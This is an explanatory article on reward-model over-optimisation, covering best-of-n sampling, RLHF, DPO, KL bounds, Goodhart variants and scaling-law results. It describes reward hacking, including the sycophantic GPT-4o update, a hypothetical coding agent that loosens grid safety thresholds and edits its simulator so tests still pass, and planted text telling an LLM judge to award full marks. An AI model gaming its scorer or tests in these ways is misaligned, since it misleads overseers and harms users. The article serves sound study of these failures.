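# Reward-model over-optimisation and the limits of best-of-n sampling and iterative refinement

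## What does it mean to optimise a model's answers against a preference score?

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, but a plausible continuation is often not a good answer. Developers therefore optimise the model's answers to score highly for quality. The score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or from an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade or compare answers. Developers can sample many answers and keep the one that scores highest, change the model's weights, or have the model revise an answer.

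The preference score is a proxy for true quality, which is harder to measure. Optimisation raises the proxy score, and that score ought to track true quality, such as whether the answer is correct or whether a person would still prefer it after thinking it over. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the practical reason for using a proxy. People have to check a claim carefully to judge its factual accuracy, which is too expensive to do for every answer a model produces.

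### From comparisons to a score

A preference score is built from a large set of choices. For each one, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on post-training (the training that follows pretraining), both responses explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The annotator picks the one that names Rayleigh scattering over the one that ends with "it's basically just physics".

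A reward model is itself a language model, with an added final layer that outputs a single number for a whole response. To fit those numbers to the choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, that an annotator will choose A. A gap of three points would give about 0.95. Training adjusts the weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. Picking B shifts the scores in B's favour, by more than picking A would shift them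 in A's.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for reward models that learn from pairs. Lambert calls it a useful approximation, not a law of nature. It puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, but people's preferences do not always fit on one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that the formula cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

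For an LLM judge, the developer writes a prompt instead of fitting a model. A widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, tells the model to act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers, explain its comparison, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Other prompts ask for a grade or a check against a list of criteria. Lambert reports that such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks, but they cost less to set up and developers use them widely, both to evaluate models and to train them. The distinction between the two is also becoming less clear. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of models from the French company Mistral, describes fine-tuning a language model to read a conversation with two candidate responses and predict which one people would prefer.

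### Selecting, training and revising

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n sampling:

1. Draw n responses to the prompt, independently, from the reference model, meaning the model as it stood before any optimisation against the score.
2. Score each response with the reward model or judge.
3. Return the response with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie.

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and does all its extra computation when the model is used. That computation can be worthwhile. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning, though OpenAI adds that the 64 attempts could also visit many more websites. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query, often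 rely on related techniques. Developers also use best-of-n to make training data. They generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on those. Lambert calls this variant rejection sampling (other authors use that name for best-of-n itself) and lists Llama 2 Chat and an early Anthropic assistant among the models whose developers used it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the weights. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions and then fit a reward model to comparisons. After that the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual quantity to maximise is

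average score − β × KL(optimised model ‖ reference model)

where KL divergence measures how far the model's answers have moved from the reference model, and β sets the price of moving.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. In the best solution to the RLHF objective, each answer's probability equals its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the score gives every answer an implied score, equal to β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a constant for the prompt. DPO puts the implied score into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels, and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The implied score is still a proxy, although no separate model computes it. In its basic form, DPO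 also generates no new answers during training, which, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, removes work that reinforcement learning needs.

Recent model reports describe different versions of DPO, used at different points in training. The Ministral developers use an online version, in which the current model produces two responses, the preference model ranks them, and training continues on the resulting pair. They found that this matched human preferences significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes DPO on fixed data followed by DPO on fresh responses, with a language model as the judge. Its 70-billion-parameter model went through reinforcement learning before DPO. In *Thomson* (2026), two stages of DPO instead prepare the model for reinforcement learning, because ordinary fine-tuning on example answers had damaged its general abilities.

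Preference scores are no longer the only target in post-training. The online text of Lambert's RLHF Book places preference tuning between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is right. That third kind of training has taken a fast-growing share of computation. Preference tuning still handles style, tone and other qualities for which no such check exists.

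Iterative refinement revises a model's answer without changing its weights. The model writes a draft, and a judge, a test suite or the model itself returns feedback or a score. The draft and feedback are added to the prompt and the model writes again, repeating the process until the score is high enough or it reaches a set number of rounds. Coding and research agents commonly work this way during a task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes refinement from persistent prompt optimisation, in which developers revise the standing instructions that a model sees with every later input. A misleading line in those shared instructions can affect a whole class of answers, whereas a misleading explanation left in after one refinement loop may affect only one.

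### When the score and the quality part company

Goodhart's law is the general warning about proxies. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Lambert's *Lecture 9* traces the version now common to a 1996 essay by Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage covers at least four distinct mechanisms and does not quantify how much pressure is too much.

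Over-optimisation is the range in which true quality falls as the proxy score rises. Quality often rises first and falls only later, so a procedure may improve answers considerably before it enters that range. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. With over-optimisation, the score improves on new prompts as well as old ones, but it no longer measures what its designers wanted.

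OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users to an absurd degree. The model even encouraged a user who felt like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the developers had added a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its signal overpowered the others during reinforcement learning. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and trial users preferred it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery.

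Reward hacking means raising the proxy score through the scorer's errors or omissions, whether true quality falls or just fails to rise. The term therefore covers some cases that over-optimisation does not. Wahi describes a production system for identifying defects in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate for "rationale alignment", as judged by a language model, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had the system write in the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects did not change. Because measured precision did not fall, this would not count as over-optimisation, although anyone looking only at the pass rate would have seen a large improvement.

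Optimisation cannot exploit every error in a proxy. Best-of-n, for example, goes wrong only if the error changes which answer scores highest. Suppose a reward model scores every answer exactly five points too high. As Wahi observes of any constant error, it still ranks the answers as true quality does, so best-of-n returns the same answer as it would with a perfect scorer. Under RLHF, the five points raise the average score of every possible model equally, so the best model stays the same. Fitting to comparisons could not detect the offset, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same 73% chance that the first answer is preferred as scores of 2 and 1. An offset that varies from prompt to prompt is also harmless to best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

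### Measuring how hard one has pushed

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) puts a number on how far optimisation has moved a model's answers from their starting point. For an optimised distribution π and a reference distribution π₀, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of zero means nothing has changed. If a procedure keeps only the top 1% of the reference model's responses, each response it keeps becomes 100 times as probable as before, and the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Developers generally want a large gain in score with a small divergence, because a model that stays close to the reference model tends to keep the abilities it already had.

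For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers had treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that for the two to be equal, the scores must vary continuously and each score must belong to a single response, so that no two draws ever tie. Giving different responses different scores is not enough, because the same response can be drawn twice, and the second copy adds nothing.

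Beirami and colleagues show how much this can matter using a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula's value grows without limit. Real prompts can show a milder version of the same problem. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula is already noticeably too high at around 20 samples. It is close for long answers to open questions, which seldom repeat word for word. Because any error in the formula is an overestimate, published comparisons that rely on it make best-of-n look somewhat less efficient than it is.

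| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

The last column gives another bound from Beirami and colleagues, n/(n + 1), on how often the selected response can beat a single fresh draw from the reference model when the proxy score decides the winner. All n + 1 draws come from the same model, so each is equally likely to score highest, and n of them belong to the best-of-n side. A 99.6% win rate on the proxy can therefore result from the number of draws alone, and is not evidence that the answers are good.

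The divergence grows slowly because best-of-n can only choose among n responses drawn from the reference model. A response's chance of being selected is therefore at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw, so the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities cannot exceed log n. Most selected responses score slightly below the best the model could produce, which accounts for the subtracted term of nearly one nat. Once n is large, doubling the number of samples doubles the compute and adds about 0.69 nats of divergence.

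OpenAI concluded that best-of-n is practical only for small amounts of optimisation. In settings such as summarisation, its researchers could usually take reinforcement learning to about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

The comparison is rough, however. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, partly because a model can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor true quality. They advise against using KL to compare methods. Revision in rounds has no equivalent of the log n ceiling, because each round gives the model new text. Wahi notes that adding a single line to a prompt can change a model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may have little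 effect.

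## Why does choosing the highest score eventually pick worse answers?

A proxy score is the sum of two things: an answer's true quality and the scorer's error. The top-scoring answer in a batch is usually above average on both, so best-of-n selects for error as well as for quality. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together:

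- In the regressional kind, the score contains noise, and selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise.
- In the extremal kind, selection reaches unusual answers, for which the usual link between score and quality no longer holds.
- In the causal kind, someone changes a feature that used to accompany quality, and quality does not follow.
- In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own goals takes advantage of the score.

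### Noise makes the score too optimistic

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the reward model adds independent bell-shaped noise with the same spread. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41 points (√2). The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the answer best-of-100 picks scores on average about 3.55 points above the mean.

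Only half of that gain is real. Gao and colleagues give the rule for independent Gaussian noise:

expected gain in quality = gain in proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half, and quality rises to 1.77 points above average. With a perfect scorer, it would rise to 2.51 points above average.

More samples still help. Best-of-1,000 raises the proxy score by 4.58 points and quality by 2.29. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of quality, best-of-100 would still improve quality, though by only 0.79 points. Under these assumptions quality always rises with the score, so noise of this kind cannot explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, and they concluded that their reward models must also have had another kind of error.

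*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Someone who knows both variances can halve the predicted gain in advance. This removes the forecast's bias but doesn't change the ranking, so the same answer is still chosen.

### A rare answer that the scorer overrates

Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a serious defect, such as an invented but impressive citation, and the reward model always scores these answers above the rest. Best-of-n then returns a defective answer whenever the n samples include one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% for 16 samples and 63% for 1,000.

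The table adds this defect to the noisy scorer above and assumes that a defective answer is three points worse than average.

| n | Chance that a defective answer appears | Average quality, noise only | Average quality, noise and defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | −3.00 |

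Quality peaks at 50 to 60 samples. Up to that point, extra samples mostly turn up better ordinary answers. Those gains shrink as n grows, while the chance of drawing an answer with the defect rises almost in proportion to n at first. The defect is also easy to miss beforehand, because a spot check of 300 random answers would contain no example of it about three times in four.

Rare defects are one way the extremal kind arises. Manheim and Garrabrant give two general causes. The scorer may have learned a rule that is only roughly right where there was data, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and adds that extremal effects are harder to anticipate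 because behaviour changes sharply.

The same thing happens with answer length in language models. Gao and colleagues imagine training data in which longer answers are always better. A reward model trained on this data would learn to keep rewarding extra length, even past the point where it stops helping. They had seen optimised models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

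With enough samples, best-of-n finds kinds of answers that the reward model rarely saw in training, even though every answer comes from the reference model. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons for their reward models, which is 200,000 answers. A defect that occurs once in 100,000 answers would appear about twice in such a dataset, too seldom for a model to learn much about it. A best-of-60,000 search, the largest they ran, would include it at least once 45% of the time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how strong optimisation generally moves a model towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal effects caused most of the fall they measured.

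### Changing the answer and gaming the scorer

Length can also mislead for a causal reason. Suppose informative answers tend to be long because they contain more facts. A reward model may then learn to score length itself. If a developer tells or trains the language model to write more, it can add words without adding facts, and length is then no longer a reliable sign of quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal kind for interventions like this one. Choosing among finished answers does not change how the model wrote them, so the longer ones are still more informative on average. Selection can still go wrong, but through regressional or extremal effects. Gao and colleagues also apply the term to selection, where they expect the effect to behave much like noise. The stricter usage separates selection from training and iterative refinement, which can both produce padding that the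 reference model would almost never have written.

The adversarial kind needs a second agent. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the possibly legendary story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. In a language-model system, the second agent could be someone who plants text on a web page telling an LLM judge to award full marks. It could also be the model that writes the answers, if it can work out what the scorer rewards and has reason to exploit it. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models capable of them.

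### When extreme errors are common

The noise in the first example had light tails, meaning that large errors become rare very quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

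A simple form of selection keeps only answers that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues assume that error is independent of quality. If error has heavy tails and quality has sufficiently lighter ones, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of the reference model. This happens because a very high score then nearly always comes from an enormous error, which is as likely for a bad answer as for a good one. If error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores when error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has.

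Independent noise can therefore produce a gain followed by a loss if its tails are heavy, but it cannot take average quality below the starting point. For any given amount of error, a better answer still scores higher than a worse one, so selection never favours an answer for being bad. The fall to −3 in the table required an error specific to bad answers.

Heavy tails also weaken KL divergence as a safeguard. The central theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns a reference model whose scores have heavy tails. For any target score, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some altered model reaches the target within the limit. The proof makes extremely high scores slightly more common. Take a score that exceeds t with probability 1/t³:

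- Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 points to the average and costs 0.15 nats.
- Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, and costs only 0.0003 nats.

For scores on a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the same 15-point gain would cost at least 112 nats.

This theorem does not assume that error and quality are independent. If quality has light tails, a tiny KL divergence leaves average quality almost unchanged, so the altered model gets an enormous proxy score but its answers are hardly better on average than the reference model's. Keeping the divergence small, or penalising it during training, therefore cannot guarantee that a higher score means better answers.

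Kwa and colleagues prove a guarantee only for a more favourable case, in which error and quality are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit. Relaxing the KL penalty towards zero then makes average quality grow without limit. They also caution that, although their theorem shows bad models exist, training may find other high-scoring models instead. The problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded. Such bad models would be hard to reproduce with best-of-n, which can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. The first change in the example would take ten million samples per prompt.

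Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by examining two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Training Llama to produce the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model and raised its average score by a few hundredths of a point, so the sequence was not an efficient way to exploit Starling.

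These results suggest light tails, but only two models were tested, and the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues had measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, a scorer rates very good and very bad answers exactly but adds noise to the scores of mediocre ones. The noise has twice the spread of quality, so nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre answers. The errors average zero and have light tails, but strong selection still fails to find the best answers.

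### Four shapes of curve

The examples so far have included steady gains and gains followed by losses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) adds two more possibilities: quality may fall from the first extra sample, or fall at first and then recover. The paper ranks all the reference model's answers by proxy score and considers the average quality at each percentile. Best-of-n returns an answer at percentile u (counted from 0 to 1) with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the selected answers concentrate at the top of the ranking as n grows. The median selected answer is at the 71st percentile for two samples, about the 99.3rd for 100 and about the 99.93rd for 1,000.

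Wahi's exact example with five possible answers shows that the position of a scoring error in the ranking can change how average quality varies with the number of samples. The reference model's average quality is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, the scorer overrates two uncommon answers and gives its top score to a poor answer that appears 0.5% of the time. Average quality rises to 0.68 at eight samples, falls to about 0.29 at 100 and approaches 0.10 as more are drawn. In the other version, the scorer overrates a worthless answer that the model gives half the time, and average quality falls to 0.18 with only two samples.

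*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) found the same distinction in an experiment. Selecting answers with a sound check that executed them raised true reward steadily to 0.83. With a learned verifier, true reward peaked near 512 samples and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the verifier's score kept rising. Khalaf and colleagues deliberately produced a gain followed by a loss. For 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, they made the scorer correct everywhere except in a top slice, where higher scores went with lower quality.

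The curve's shape depends mostly on two properties. The first is whether percentile and quality are positively correlated across the reference model's ordinary answers. If they are, a second sample helps. The second is whether quality rises or falls at the very top of the ranking, which determines whether adding samples helps or hurts once there are very many. If the correlation is positive but quality falls at the top, answers improve at first and then get worse. The reverse can happen when a scorer overrates a common style of mediocre answer but still ranks the few excellent answers highest.

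Khalaf and colleagues offer a slightly different rule, based on whether quality rises or falls at the lowest and highest percentiles. The lowest percentiles are a poor guide to whether best-of-n helps at first. Suppose quality climbs from 0 to 1 over the bottom tenth of the ranking, then falls steadily back to 0. Their rule predicts an initial gain, but best-of-2 already lowers average quality from 0.50 to 0.37.

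They also state that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded measure of quality. That is true if quality itself turns at most once along the ranking, but not in general. For example, the bottom half of the ranking could be wrong, the next 49% right, the next 0.99% wrong and the top 0.01% right. Best-of-8 would then give a right answer 92% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10% of the time and best-of-100,000 almost always. A search that assumes a single peak could therefore settle on the wrong n.

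### Why safe proxies are so rare

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) worked out when there is a score that can be raised without ever lowering true quality. It calls a proxy score hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, where the first has a higher average proxy score than the second but lower true quality. For a language model answering one prompt, a policy is a set of probabilities for its possible answers.

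Their first illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here only if together they are worth no more than each room it rewards.

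If policies can mix behaviours in any proportion, almost no proxy is unhackable, meaning that a higher average score never comes with lower average quality. Suppose three answers have true quality 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0, 2 and 3. A model that always gives the middle answer has an average score of 2 and an average quality of 1. A model that gives the worst and best answers equally often averages 1.5 on both, so it has a lower score but higher quality. Averages depend linearly on the probabilities, so a proxy must get the relative size of every gap right as well as the order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, an unhackable proxy either ranks them exactly as true quality does or gives them all the same score.

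Exceptions exist when the list of policies is finite. According to the corrected version of the result in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), any true reward then has an unhackable proxy that orders the policies differently and still distinguishes between some of them, provided that the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but a developer who does not know the true reward still has to find it.

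The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no optimiser would ever move from one to the other. The three-answer scorer ranks its answers perfectly, so best-of-n does no harm with it, because best-of-n uses only the order. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test for proxies that correlate with true reward under a base policy. It counts reward hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. At 100 samples, the noisy scorer with the rare defect has not been hacked by this standard, although true reward has already peaked. By 1,000 samples, it has been.

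### Choosing among a vast number of outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed proxy safe. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score, where the score depends only on the outcome. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get even one code change accepted.

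Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. D is a KL divergence that grows as the required level of safety moves further above what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward. If the safety level is 0.5, the arbitrary-reward level is 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information. A preference comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many comparisons. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. Identifying one safe outcome is of little use if the agent probably cannot reach it, so the proxy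 has to identify many alternatives.

The theorem relies on a strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one outcome is bad therefore gives no information about a nearly identical one, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises from examples. Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes form groups that share a reward and the proxy generalises perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a group. In a deterministic environment where either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are, that chance is no higher than the chance of reaching a single outcome, so the grouping does not reduce the 1/p factor. How far these results apply to a real reward model depends on how well it generalises to unfamiliar outcomes, which neither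 theorem measures.

The conclusion also depends on full optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any information budget above zero, there is a proxy and a limited strength of optimisation that together do better than the uninformed starting point. The proof assumes only that some of the equally good starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. A developer who already has a reward model cannot learn from the proof how much optimisation would help.

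## How do measured and true quality change as optimisation gets stronger?

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that true quality rose and then fell as they optimised harder against a reward model. They hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on their choices. They then trained summarisers against one of these reward models, using reinforcement learning with a range of KL penalties, and raters compared the results with summaries that Reddit users had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters preferred them much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predictions went with worse summaries.

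They also tried best-of-n, with up to 2,048 samples per post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They scored the samples with each of three reward models and with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, human preference peaked at fewer samples than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

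Some of the reward models' errors were easy to find. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end, although the posters were not asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the added question about two times in three, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it about one time in four.

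Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that true quality, meaning whether the final answer is right, peaked as optimisation got stronger. They collected 8,500 primary-school maths problems and had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the system returned the solution that the verifier rated highest.

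In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments with 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial" solutions that fool the verifier. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is closer to an extremal effect than an adversarial one, because no opponent wrote those solutions. Performance with the learned verifier in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* peaked at a similar point, near 512 samples.

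Performance rose substantially before it peaked. With 100 solutions per problem, the 6-billion-parameter system slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 solutions in most of their experiments because this gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of compute.

### A gold model in place of human raters

A precise curve needs far more ratings than these experiments had. The differences in quality are often small, and researchers must measure them at many strengths of optimisation and for many reward models. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a gold reward model, and proceeded in four steps:

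1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for its InstructGPT project, and defined its score as true quality.
2. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold model marked the better answer in each pair, which gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept 10,000 of these for testing.
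3. They trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised the language model against each proxy, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores along the way.

They normalise the gold scores so that the reference model's answers have a mean of zero and a variance of one. A gain of 1 is therefore one standard deviation of those answers' gold scores.

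One large pool of N answers is enough to estimate the result of best-of-n for every n up to N. OpenAI describes a method that averages the results over every possible group of n answers from the pool. With the pool ranked by proxy score from worst to best, the answer in position k wins in C(k − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. That fraction is the answer's weight in the average. With a pool of four and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. When n equals N, all the weight falls on the top-ranked answer, so a measured curve is noisier at its far end than in the middle.

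Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fitted the gold scores. If R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which quality rises, and β determines how quickly the gains shrink. Both differ between reward models. The researchers also fitted them separately for the two methods, so their values can't be compared between the two formulas.

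The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted the gold scores when they ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly linearly with d, though a straight line did not fit best-of-n well.

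### Where the peak lies

The best-of-n formula expands to αd − βd², a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α / 2β

Putting this value back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R = α² / 2β − α² / 4β = α² / 4β

The maximum score occurs at a distance of α/2β, which a caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score itself. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach.

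| n | KL (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 1,408 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 1.02 |

The peak is very flat when plotted against the number of samples. A hundred samples give 94% of the largest possible gain, and 60,000 samples lose only 7% of it. Quality would return to its starting level at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. With this scorer, drawing too many samples mainly wastes computation while the proxy score keeps rising.

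With a worse scorer, true quality starts to fall after far fewer samples. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at about six samples and is back to its starting level by about 150.

For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), with height βd. Because the ratio α/β appears in an exponent, small changes in β move the peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence (d²) of 7.4 nats to 20 nats.

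These curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 samples, it was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

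### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allow more optimisation. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size, while for reinforcement learning one value of α fitted every size. The researchers could use these trends to predict the highest gold score reached by optimising against a proxy of a given size.

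A moderate reduction in β can greatly increase the best number of samples. If β falls from 0.2 to 0.15 in the illustration above, the peak moves from 6.25 to 11.1 nats, or from about 1,400 to about 180,000 samples, while the gain at the peak rises only from 1.25 to 1.67. This is one reason a value of n that suits one reward model is a poor guide to the right value for another.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to regressional effects, and β mostly to extremal effects. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller β because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

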